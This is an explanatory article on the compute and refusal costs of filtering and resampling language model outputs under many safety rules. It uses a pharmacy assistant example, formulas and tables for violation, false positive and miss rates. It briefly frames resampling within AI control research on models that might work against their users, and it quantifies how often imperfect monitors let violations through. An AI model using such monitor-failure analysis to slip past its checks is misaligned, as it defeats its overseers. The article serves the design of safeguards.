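# The cost of filtering and resampling AI outputs under many safety constraints

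## How filter-and-resample works and what it costs

Filter-and-resample enforces rules on the text that a language model produces. The model writes a complete output, one or more checks run on it, and if any check fails, the system discards the output and has the model write a new one from the same prompt. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Developers use many variations of it to keep personal data, dangerous advice or malformed code from reaching users. Researchers in AI control, who study how people can use a model safely even if it might be working against them, also consider resampling. The method is easy to add to an existing system because it doesn't change the model. The extra computation it requires depends mostly on how many rules apply at once and how often the model breaks them, but mistaken checks also add to it.

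### Why a second attempt differs from the first

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Two runs on the same prompt diverge at the first token where the random picks differ, and each then continues from its own text. The same prompt can therefore produce one reply to a customer that ends with a delivery date and another that ends with a stranger's phone number.

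A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of the word "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory produces the same text every time.

In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. They differed because the changing load on the server altered the order in which the hardware added numbers, and therefore how it rounded them. However, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, and 992 had the same next token. If a rule violation is in the shared text,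 trying again at temperature 0 reproduces it, so resampling needs real randomness in the draws.

### The loop, with an example

A customer-service assistant for an online pharmacy might have to obey five rules. It must not reveal another person's private data, give medical advice, use toxic language, promise refunds outside company policy, or mention competitors. Commercial filters cover rules like these. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers define forbidden topics, ban words such as competitor names, and filter sensitive information. Each rule is a constraint, and a monitor is the program or model that judges whether an output satisfies it.

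A customer asks about a late parcel of allergy tablets. The first draft says a neighbour signed for it and gives the neighbour's full name and phone number, so the privacy monitor rejects it. The second draft gives directions to the collection point but adds that the customer could double the dose of some older tablets in the meantime, so the medical-advice monitor rejects it. The third draft gives the directions and a tracking link, and all five monitors pass it. The customer sees only this draft and isn't told about the other two. If the drafts had kept failing, the system would have stopped after a preset number of attempts and either apologised or passed the conversation to an employee.

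Six symbols describe the loop:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Number of constraints | How many rules apply to one output at once | 5 |
| ε | Violation rate | Probability that one generated output breaks a given constraint | How often a draft contains medical advice |
| r | False positive rate | Probability that a monitor rejects an output that satisfies its constraint | The privacy monitor mistakes the pharmacy's own phone number for a customer's |
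| m | Miss rate | Probability that a monitor passes an output that breaks its constraint | A hint about dosage gets past the medical-advice monitor |
| s | Acceptance probability | Probability that one attempt passes every monitor | The chance that any one draft reaches the customer |
| M | Attempt cap | Number of attempts after which the system gives up and refuses or falls back | Perhaps 5 |

Using a single ε for every rule is a simplification, since an assistant may break a rule against medical advice far more often than one against insults. Joint compliance is the share of outputs that satisfy all k constraints. If the monitors never err, s equals joint compliance and can only fall as the company adds rules, so retries become more frequent.

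Calculations about the loop often assume that failures are independent across constraints and across attempts. Under the first assumption, an output that breaks one constraint is no more or less likely to break another. The second means that a failure on a prompt doesn't change the probability that the next attempt at it will fail. Both assumptions can be wrong. The second fails, for example, when a customer asks outright how many tablets to take, because draft after draft will contain medical advice.

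Deployed systems often use only part of this loop, or modify it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, has the filter. According to its developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a further call to a language model checks each answer for personal data, advice on anything illegal, political rhetoric and other unwanted content, and returns the numbers of any rules the answer triggered. *Output guardrails* (2024) records the design the developers chose that year, which then showed the user a message saying that the answer had triggered a guardrail.

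*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay that comes closer to the full loop. The system writes summaries for contested payments. It generates several candidates in parallel, scores each for personal data, harmful content, format and business rules, and stops once a candidate reaches a threshold or time runs out. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds. Because the score is a weighted average, the test is less strict than rejecting a candidate whenever any monitor rejects it. With ten equally weighted checks and a threshold of 0.9, a candidate could fail one check completely and still pass.

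### What else a system can do after a rejection

Generating a new output is only one way to respond to a failed check. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking the output and showing a standard message, masking sensitive details with tags such as {NAME}, or only recording the problem. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a university policy assistant, corrects minor violations automatically and rejects answers with major ones. At eBay, Sundar and Morabia send human reviewers the candidates that stay below the threshold.

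Redaction and automatic repair take little compute when the offending part can be removed without damaging the rest. A program can cut a phone number out of a delivery message and leave the rest usable, but it can't do the same with advice about doses that runs through a whole paragraph. Even a simple repair may leave nonsense. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Validator on fail actions*, the company's software for checking model outputs turns "damn you!" into "you!".

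That software also offers re-asking, which is similar to resampling. The system sends the model a prompt that explains which check failed, as Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes, and the developer sets how many times it may do so, which amounts to choosing M. For the customer who wants to know how many tablets to take, re-asking seems more likely to work, because plain resampling repeats the prompt that led to the failed output. But each re-ask lengthens the prompt, and the new output no longer comes from the original prompt's distribution.

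Plain resampling is appealing because it works with any rule that a monitor can judge, and developers don't need to retrain the model or access its internals.

### What the accepted outputs look like

With perfect monitors, resampling also preserves the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies, which most competing methods do not. Suppose the model has only four possible replies to a prompt. It produces A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 10% and D 10%, and A and D break a rule. The loop never delivers A or D. It delivers B three times as often as C, as the model alone would, so the customer gets B 75% of the time and C 25% of the time.

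The general proof starts with P(y), the probability that the model produces output y in one attempt. Perfect monitors accept every permitted output and nothing else, so s is the sum of P(y) over all permitted outputs. The loop delivers a permitted y on attempt n if the first n − 1 attempts fail and the nth produces y, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ · P(y). Adding this up over all n gives P(y)/s, which is the model's distribution restricted to permitted outputs. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) sets this distribution as the target for exact methods. A cap on attempts removes the later terms of the sum, which reduces the total by the same proportion for every permitted y. The cap therefore causes refusals but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outputs that are delivered.

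Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, treat preserving these relative probabilities as what separates proper conditioning on a rule from other ways of producing compliant text. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) calls rejection sampling the simplest unbiased approach. Constrained decoding, which excludes offending tokens while the model is still writing, usually distorts the distribution of outputs. Because rejection sampling avoids this distortion, if the pharmacy has tested its assistant's tone and accuracy, customers will see the same distribution of replies it tested, with the noncompliant ones removed.

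Filtering can make replies less helpful on average, even when the loop samples exactly from the model's distribution of compliant drafts, because it changes the mix of replies. If 80% of drafts are specific and helpful but half of those break some rule, and the other 20% are vague but always compliant, then a third of delivered replies are vague, up from a fifth without filtering.

The bigger limitation is that the method assumes a perfect checker. Research on exact sampling deals mostly with formal constraints, such as valid JSON (a data format) or valid test files for a database, which a program can check without error. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of rule, so in principle it also applies to safety rules, but no program can decide without error whether a sentence is medical advice. With real monitors, the accepted outputs follow the model's distribution restricted to whatever the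 monitors pass, which includes violations they miss and excludes good replies they wrongly reject.

### The four costs

The loop spends generation compute, monitor compute and the user's time, and it leaves some harmless requests without an answer.

Generating a discarded draft takes as much compute as generating a delivered one of the same length. Lipkin and colleagues note that rejection sampling is a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its result is exact but its running time depends on chance. When the model rarely satisfies the constraint, it usually needs many attempts. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, for database test files that fit a strict grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples did, which suggests about 250 attempts per usable file. The grammar is a demanding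 format rule, so this figure shows how many attempts resampling can take in a hard case. A customer-service company should expect fewer, because most replies about a late parcel will break no safety rule.

Checking each new draft adds to the compute used to generate it. A word list needs almost no compute, but a monitor that is itself a language model can need a good deal, especially if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Monitors that do this are more robust, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), but the extra text makes them hard to use in high-traffic, real-time services.

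In pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, largely because the team put accuracy ahead of speed. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Each retry would add another generation and another round of checks to the wait. A system can generate its attempts in parallel, as eBay's does, but it then spends compute on drafts it may not need.

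Checking finished outputs also interferes with streaming, where the user reads the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. The system can't take back a sentence that the user has already read. The Government Digital Service found that users liked streaming, but adding it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails.

The last cost is the false refusal, a harmless request that gets no answer, whatever the cause. The model may decline to answer a harmless question about a parcel. The monitors may wrongly reject good drafts until the attempts run out, or every draft may really break a rule even though the question was harmless. Researchers usually study over-refusal as a fault of the assistant, but *FreoStream* (2026) separates out cases where the model would have given a safe and helpful answer and an external guardrail blocks the exchange. The distinction matters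 to an engineer looking for the fault, but the customer gets no answer either way, so it makes sense to count all these cases together. The GOV.UK Chat developers' *Output guardrails* singled out the false positive rate for particular attention early on. Two years later, Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) still describes balancing safety with natural conversation as a central design challenge.

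### Three places to intervene

A developer can reduce these costs by changing the generator, the monitors or the number of separate checks. Training, better instructions and constrained decoding change the generator and are meant to lower ε. Changes to the monitors can lower r and m or reduce the compute needed for checking. In a cascade, for instance, a monitor that uses little compute checks every output and passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more.

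A system can run fewer separate checks without dropping any rules. The GOV.UK Chat team added an output guardrail after adversarial testing exposed problems that the team didn't think better prompts could fix. *Output guardrails* describes three options the team considered, which were one model call per rule, a single call covering all the rules, and a fine-tuned model. Separate calls would be transparent and flexible, but they would use more tokens, take longer and cost more than a single call. The single call would need a long, complex prompt that might fail. The team chose the single call after tests showed good accuracy, but it was also working to a deadline for a live pilot and never completed the comparison with fine-tuning.

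Merging the checks in this way saves monitor compute and may change how often good drafts fail, but it does not change ε, because a draft that gives away the neighbour's phone number needs replacing whether one monitor reads it or five. Improving the generator does not eliminate false positives, so even a model that never broke a rule would still lose some of its replies to them.

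## How the number of retries grows with the number of constraints

Retries increase with the number of rules even if monitors never err, because a draft has to satisfy all k rules at once. Monitor errors add more retries, but we assume for now that every monitor is perfect, so s equals joint compliance.

### From the violation rate to the mean number of attempts

Take one prompt, and give every rule the same violation rate ε. A draft satisfies any single rule with probability 1 − ε. If violations are independent across constraints, these probabilities multiply:

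s = (1 − ε)ᵏ

With the pharmacy's five rules and a violation rate of 2% each, s is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. This calculation requires violations of the five rules to be independent all together. Finding no correlation between any two rules doesn't establish that, because three events can be independent in every pair and still depend on one another as a group.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive the same law for a chain of N reasoning steps, where each step fails independently with probability ε and a single failure makes the answer wrong. The success rate is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which they prove is at most e^(−εN). *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions while coding, uses this multiplication of probabilities to explain why joint compliance falls so fast as instructions accumulate.

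If attempts are also independent, each one passes with probability s no matter how many have failed before it. The number of attempts needed to get a pass then follows a geometric distribution, in which the first pass comes on attempt n with probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ · s. The mean number of attempts, A, includes the first attempt, which the system always makes. That attempt fails with probability 1 − s, and the system then needs another A attempts on average. So A = 1 + (1 − s)A, which gives A = 1/s.

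This is a standard result. *Sampling Lovász Local Lemma For General Constraint Satisfaction Solutions In Near-Linear Time* (2022), a paper on drawing random solutions to systems of constraints, describes it as well known. Lipkin and colleagues state it for drawing single tokens.

Some requests need far more attempts than the mean. When s is 0.133, the mean is 7.5 attempts and half of all requests pass within five, but about one in a hundred needs more than 32. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that no fixed number of attempts guarantees an acceptable sample.

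### Why kε decides the cost

When ε is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is close to −ε. The logarithm of s is then close to −kε, which gives a rule of thumb:

mean attempts = 1/s ≈ e^(kε)

If a model breaks each of k rules with probability ε, its drafts contain kε violations on average. That average is two whether the model breaks each of 100 rules 2% of the time or each of 200 rules 1% of the time. If violations occur independently, about e⁻², or 13.5%, of drafts have none in either case, so both models need about the same number of attempts to produce a draft without violations.

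The values below come from the formulas, not from measurements.

| Violation rate ε | Constraints k | kε | s | Mean attempts 1/s | Rule of thumb e^(kε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 66.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 13.3% | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 57 | 55 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 81.8% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 13.4% | 7.5 | 7.4 |
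| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of rules squares the mean number of attempts, for example from 7.5 to 57. Halving the violation rate reduces the mean to its square root. A long list of rules doesn't by itself require many attempts: a system with 200 rules and a violation rate of 0.1% needs fewer than one with 20 rules and a rate of 2%. To keep the mean below two attempts, the number of rules times the violation rate (kε) has to stay below about 0.69. That allows a violation rate of up to 0.69% with 100 rules and 0.35% with 200.

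If the violation rates differ between rules, their sum replaces kε. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives medical advice in 10% of drafts and breaks each of the other four rules in 0.5%, so the sum is 0.12. Halving the rate of medical advice lowers the sum to 0.07, while eliminating every violation of the other four rules lowers it only to 0.10.

Lipkin and colleagues express the same growth in terms of information theory. The logarithm of 1/s equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and unfiltered distributions, which measures how much filtering changes the distribution of the model's outputs. They state this for single tokens, but it also holds for complete outputs. The number of attempts therefore grows exponentially with the divergence, and kε is an estimate of that divergence.

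The number of retries grows exponentially because a draft that breaks any constraint is discarded whole. Jerrum (2021), in *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling*, notes the same weakness in classical rejection sampling, where valid combinations can become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. He analyses a method that redraws only the variables involved in a broken constraint. The basic form of this method gives the right distribution when two constraints that share a variable can never fail together. Ordinary prose doesn't fit that description, because each sentence depends on the ones before it.

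The number of retries doesn't have to grow exponentially if a task splits into steps that can be checked separately. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, and each attempt at a step fails its check half the time. A system that keeps every step that passes and retries only the current one needs fewer than 200 single-step attempts on average. Restarting the whole task after each failure would take about 2¹⁰⁰ complete runs. However, many safety rules apply to a reply as a whole. For example, three sentences may amount to a promise of a refund only when read together.

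### Rules whose violations overlap or conflict

The pharmacy might ban both medical advice and statements about doses. Almost every draft that breaks the second rule also breaks the first, so adding the second barely lowers s. Treating the rules as independent would overstate the number of retries.

Successes can also be correlated because they share a cause. *Sanzaru* (2026) is a benchmark in which teams of models must work out how to communicate to cut the right wires. Teams succeeded 79% of the time with one cut. If cuts were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time with five, but they succeeded 52% of the time because a team that gets its first cut right can reuse the same procedure for the rest. This example shows how such dependence arises, but it is little guide to its usual size, since each combination of model and task variant had only nine episodes and wire-cutting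 is very different from a safety rule. For rules on a single response, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that failures were close to independent across constraints.

When rules conflict, the share of drafts that pass all of them, s, is lower than it would be if the rules were independent. Suppose 30% of drafts are too long and 30% leave out a required disclaimer. Independence would give s = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But if every draft that leaves out the disclaimer is within the length limit, no draft breaks both rules, and s is only 0.40. If a company requires every reply about a late parcel to name the collection point and also forbids any mention of an address or place, s is zero for those replies, and no number of retries will help.

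Without any assumption about dependence, s still has to lie between two limits:

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ) ≤ s ≤ 1 − (largest ε)

The share of drafts that satisfy every rule is at least 1 minus the sum of the separate violation rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. This lower limit holds because the share of drafts with at least one violation can't exceed the sum, and the two are equal when no draft breaks more than one rule. The share that satisfies every rule is at most the share that satisfies the hardest rule, because a draft that satisfies them all must satisfy that one. It reaches this upper limit when every draft that breaks another rule also breaks the hardest one.

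With 20 rules, each violated 2% of the time, the probability s that an output passes every rule is between 0.60 and 0.98. The mean is therefore between 1.02 and 1.67 attempts, and the estimate of 1.5, which assumes the violations are independent, is off by less than 0.5. With 100 rules at the same rate, s could be as low as zero, so the mean could be anywhere from 1.02 attempts to infinity. Each rule's violation rate is then of little use for predicting the number of attempts, and a developer has to measure directly how often outputs pass all the rules.

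The upper limit also restricts how much the assistant can gain by following its easier rules more reliably. If 40% of drafts contain prohibited medical advice, the mean number of attempts can't fall below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however well the assistant follows its other rules. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this limit for repeated attempts, again without assuming independence. The chance that at least one of several attempts gets everything right is no greater than the chance that at least one gets the hardest part right.

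A draft must satisfy every rule to go to the customer, so it doesn't help if different drafts satisfy different rules. Suppose a draft satisfies each of two independent rules half the time, and the system makes two attempts. The chance that each rule is satisfied by at least one draft is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, but the chance that at least one draft satisfies both rules is only 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

### Prompts that keep failing

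The formulas so far describe one prompt, but a service receives many, and s differs between them. "Where is my parcel?" will nearly always produce an acceptable draft, while "How many tablets should I take?" may almost never do so. Attempts on the same prompt can be independent if each starts from that prompt with fresh randomness, but attempts across the whole service are not independent, because a failed first attempt is evidence that the prompt is hard.

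Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this variation for harmful content. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The requests therefore ranged from those that drew a harmful answer by default to those that drew none in 10,000 samples. Rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary customers send few requests like these, so the results can't be used to set ε for a pharmacy, but they show that a single value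 can't describe a safety rule across all prompts.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse or comply when given the same prompt repeatedly, and found that judging by a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. For most prompts, then, another sample is likely to bring the same verdict, which is reassuring if the first output was acceptable but means a retry is unlikely to help if it was not.

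The mean number of attempts across a service is the average of 1/s over its prompts, written E[1/s]. This is greater than 1/E[s], the figure from averaging s first, whenever s varies between prompts, and equal to it otherwise. The gap arises because hard prompts raise the mean more than easy prompts can lower it. A prompt with s = 0.05 needs 20 attempts on average, while no prompt needs fewer than one. If even a small share of prompts can never pass, the mean is infinite unless attempts are capped.

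In a hypothetical service, the chance s that an attempt passes is 0.9 for 80% of prompts and 0.05 for the other 20%. The mean number of attempts per prompt is 0.8/0.9 + 0.2/0.05, or about 4.9. The hard prompts account for 4.0 of those attempts, although they make up only a fifth of the traffic. Calculating from the average s of 0.73 would give 1/0.73, or about 1.4 attempts, which is far too low.

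The service's first attempts pass 73% of the time. Of the requests that fail once, 70% are hard, so second attempts pass only 30% of the time. Of those that fail twice, 96% are hard, and third attempts pass 9% of the time. The first-attempt pass rate doesn't show this decline, so it is safer to let the loop run on a sample of prompts and average the number of attempts, which estimates E[1/s] directly.

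Differences between prompts affect the mean number of attempts more as rules are added. Suppose half of a service's prompts never lead to violations and the other half have a violation rate of 4% for every rule, so the average is again 2%. Within each prompt, violations are independent. The mean with 20 rules is 1.6 attempts, close to the 1.5 in the table above. With 100 rules it is 30 instead of 7.5, and with 200 it is about 1,760 instead of 57. Joint compliance at 100 rules is 51%, though, compared with the 13% given by applying the product law to the average rate. Joint compliance rises whether violations cluster in the same drafts of one prompt or in the same prompts, but the first kind of clustering reduces retries, while the second greatly increases their mean number in this example.

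*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains what happens when s varies continuously. It uses data on language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and on repeated attempts to get leading AI systems to give harmful answers to 159 prompts. For each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems or prompts usually fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few cases with tiny success probabilities remained unsolved long after the others. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so it had no such cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

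The simplest case is a service where s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − s)ᴹ is then 1/(M + 1). After five attempts, one request in six is still failing, compared with about 3% if every prompt had an s of 0.5. It takes 99 attempts to reduce failures to 1%. Without a cap, the mean number of attempts is infinite, even though practically no prompt has an s of exactly zero.

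More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues show that the shape of the distribution near zero determines how quickly failures disappear. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Under this distribution, the failure rate after M attempts eventually falls in proportion to M^(−α). If α is 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts.

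Developers can estimate these parameters from a trial, using the method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). They run some attempts on each of a set of prompts, count the successes, and choose the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. Averaging (1 − s)ᴹ over that distribution then predicts the failures under any cap. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) combines this approach with a separate prediction of how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. Neither paper deals with safety rules, but the calculation needs only pass and fail counts. Such a trial can't distinguish a prompt that will never pass from one that passes once in 100,000 attempts, and the predicted mean without a cap depends heavily on that difference.

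Results from coding show that the average success rate can greatly overstate how much retrying helps. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) compares published results for two coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. If every task were equally hard, it would have solved 86.7% within five attempts, but it solved 49.5%. OpenHands solved 26.8% on the first attempt and 44.1% within five, compared with the 79.0% predicted under the same assumption. Yang attributes both gaps to some tasks being harder than others.

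The first-attempt success rate doesn't reliably predict which of two cases will benefit more from retries. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, a small model solved 8% of a set of addition problems on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A larger model solved 14% of a set of multiplication problems on its first attempt, but only 84% within 32. These percentages are rough because each set had only 50 problems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* also found that, for instructions about the response itself, five attempts brought only about two-fifths of the gain expected if attempts were independent.

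### Stopping after M attempts

For one prompt, the probability that all M attempts fail is

residual failure = (1 − s)ᴹ

Liu and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that a retry loop exhausts its budget. The mean number of attempts follows from the fact that the system makes a second attempt only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on:

mean attempts = 1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)ᴹ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − s)ᴹ)/s

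With a violation rate of 2% per rule and a cap of five attempts, 0.4% of requests fail at 20 rules, 49% at 100 and 92% at 200. Keeping failures to 1% would require a cap of 33 attempts at 100 rules and 260 at 200. When few outputs pass all k rules, the cap needed to keep failures below a share δ is about ln(1/δ) · e^(kε), where ε is the violation rate per rule. The cap therefore grows with the number of rules as fast as the mean number of attempts does.

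If all prompts have the same s, a cap doesn't reduce the average number of attempts per delivered answer, because the mean number of attempts divided by the share of requests answered is 1/s for any M. The system saves compute only by leaving some requests unanswered. A cap is more useful when prompts differ, because it limits the number of attempts on prompts whose answers are unlikely to pass. The table applies the two formulas to the invented service with 80% easy prompts and 20% hard ones.

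| Cap M | Failures predicted from the average s | Actual failures | Mean attempts per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 18.9% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.14% | 15.5% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 12.0% | 2.5 |
| 20 | practically none | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| 50 | practically none | 1.5% | 4.6 |

The first retry succeeds for 8% of all requests, mostly easy ones that had failed by chance. After that, almost all the remaining requests are hard, and each further attempt succeeds for about one in twenty of them. With a cap of five attempts, using the average s understates failures by a factor of more than 100. The company would need a cap of 59 attempts to bring failures down to 1%, although the average suggests that four would be enough. Nearly all the customers who get no answer asked hard questions, so a low overall failure rate can hide a kind of question that the assistant almost never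 answers.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues ran a capped loop of this kind in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026). A model wrote short biographies, a second model scored its confidence in each claim, and the loop accepted a biography only if the combined score passed a threshold. After 50 failed attempts, it returned a fallback. The method also had a small built-in probability of declining to answer. When that probability was very low, stricter accuracy targets made more prompts reach the cap. These were prompts for which the model rarely produced a biography that passed.

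Accuracy depended heavily on what the system returned after its last attempt. It fell short of the strictest targets under the researchers' pessimistic assumption that every prompt that ran out of attempts ended in a completely false biography, but it met them when the system declined to answer instead. A safety filter that refuses after its last attempt similarly avoids breaking its rules, but it also turns away people whose harmless questions happen to be hard for it.

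Re-asking needs a different formula because the prompt changes after the first failure. Suppose the first attempt passes with probability s₁ and each later one with probability s₂. The probability that all M attempts fail is then (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)ᴹ⁻¹, and the mean number of attempts without a cap is 1 + (1 − s₁)/s₂. If an explanation of the failure raised the chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.5 on the invented service's hard prompts, the mean for those prompts would fall from 20 attempts to 2.9.

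Yang, who derives the formula for residual failure, argues that failed attempts left in the model's context can also make the next one more likely to fail. The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula gives the observed result if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time, but Yang chose that value to match this one result, so the fit doesn't test the explanation. USEagent and OpenHands fell even further short of the rate expected under independence, with no earlier failures in their context, and differences in task difficulty could account for much of Verdent's shortfall too. Separating the two causes would require retrying the same set of tasks both with and without the failed attempts in context.

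## What happens when the monitors make mistakes

False positives (at rate r) and misses (at rate m) both become more of a problem as the list of rules grows, because each new monitor can reject good outputs and each new rule adds violations that a monitor can miss.

### Blocking without retries

The simplest system only blocks. It generates one output and refuses if any monitor objects. If the monitors err independently, an output that breaks no rule gets past all k of them with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so the share of good outputs that the system blocks is

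1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, the share of good drafts that at least one monitor rejects is 5% for the pharmacy's five monitors, 18% for 20 monitors and 63% for 100. A hundred monitors would therefore turn away most customers who only want to know where their parcel is, even though each monitor handles 99% of good drafts correctly.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the monitors making their mistakes independently. If all 100 monitors object to the same 1% of good outputs, the system blocks only that 1%, but if each objects to a different 1%, with no overlap, it blocks every good output. Monitors that run on the same underlying model probably share some of their mistakes, which would put the share of good outputs blocked below 63%.

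Even one monitor can do more harm than good if the system doesn't try again after a rejection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent's proposed fixes for real software problems, each of which a language model had scored for correctness. Submitting a fix regardless of its score solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting it only if it scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct fixes and nothing replaced them. This measure treats a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, but companies add safety filters because they consider a bad output worse than none.

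### Retrying after a false positive

A retry helps if the next draft may leave out whatever the monitor flagged. Suppose the pharmacy's privacy monitor mistakes the company's own phone number for a customer's. It rejects a draft about a late parcel that includes the number, but the next draft leaves the number out and passes. If all false positives are like this, enough retries will get past them. A generator that never breaks a rule would pass 100 monitors, each with a 1% false positive rate, on 36.6% of its attempts, so it would need 1/0.366, or about 2.7, attempts on average. With a cap of five attempts, 10% of requests would still go unanswered, even though every draft was acceptable.

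Resampling doesn't help a customer who asks for the pharmacy's phone number, because all useful drafts contain the number and the monitor rejects all of them. The loop ends in a refusal, or in a draft that passes because it doesn't answer the question. If all false positives were tied to the prompt in this way, 63% of prompts would never get a useful answer, whatever the cap on resampling.

In practice, some errors will come from the prompt and others from the wording of the draft. Suppose each source accounts for half of each monitor's 1% error rate. Then 39% of prompts can never pass, and the rest need 1.7 attempts on average. After five attempts, 40% of requests are still unanswered, compared with 10% when all the errors vary between drafts. A test that generates one draft per prompt can't reveal this difference, because the system rejects about 63% of drafts in every case. Here too, the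 developer has to test several drafts per prompt.

### The formula for k imperfect monitors

Now let the generator break rules too. An output can pass the monitor for a given constraint in two ways. It satisfies the constraint and the monitor agrees, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − r), or it breaks the constraint and the monitor misses it, which has probability εm. If violations are independent across constraints and each monitor's errors depend only on whether the output breaks its own rule, the probabilities for the k constraints multiply:

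s = [(1 − ε)(1 − r) + εm]ᵏ

If the rates differ between rules, s is the product of the bracketed terms, one for each rule. The mean number of attempts is still 1/s if attempts are independent.

The outputs that pass include some with missed violations. The probability that one attempt satisfies every constraint and also passes every monitor is [(1 − ε)(1 − r)]ᵏ, so

share of accepted outputs that satisfy every rule = [(1 − ε)(1 − r)]ᵏ / s

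With 100 constraints, a violation rate of 2% per constraint, a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, an output passes each monitor with probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.9722. It passes all 100 with probability 0.9722¹⁰⁰, or about 0.060, so the system needs about 17 attempts per accepted output, compared with 7.5 if the monitors were perfect. The share of accepted outputs that break at least one rule is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 / 0.9722)¹⁰⁰, or about 19%.

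Each monitor catches 90% of violations, and together they let through only 1.3% of noncompliant drafts, because many of those drafts break several rules and every draft has to get past 100 monitors. Noncompliant drafts still make up 19% of what customers see, because only 13% of all drafts are compliant and the monitors wrongly reject 63% of those.

When the rates are small, two approximations show what drives each cost:

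mean attempts ≈ e^(k(ε(1 − m) + r))

share of accepted outputs that break a rule ≈ 1 − e^(−kεm)

False positives add to the exponent just as violations do, so a generator that never violates a constraint still needs about e^(kr) attempts. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time with 100 constraints, calculated with the exact formulas.

| Violation rate ε | False positive rate r | Miss rate m | Mean attempts | Accepted outputs that break a rule |
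|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 7.5 | 0% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 16.8 | 18.6% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 6.8 | 18.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 20.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 3.3 | 2.0% |
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 2.7 | 0% |

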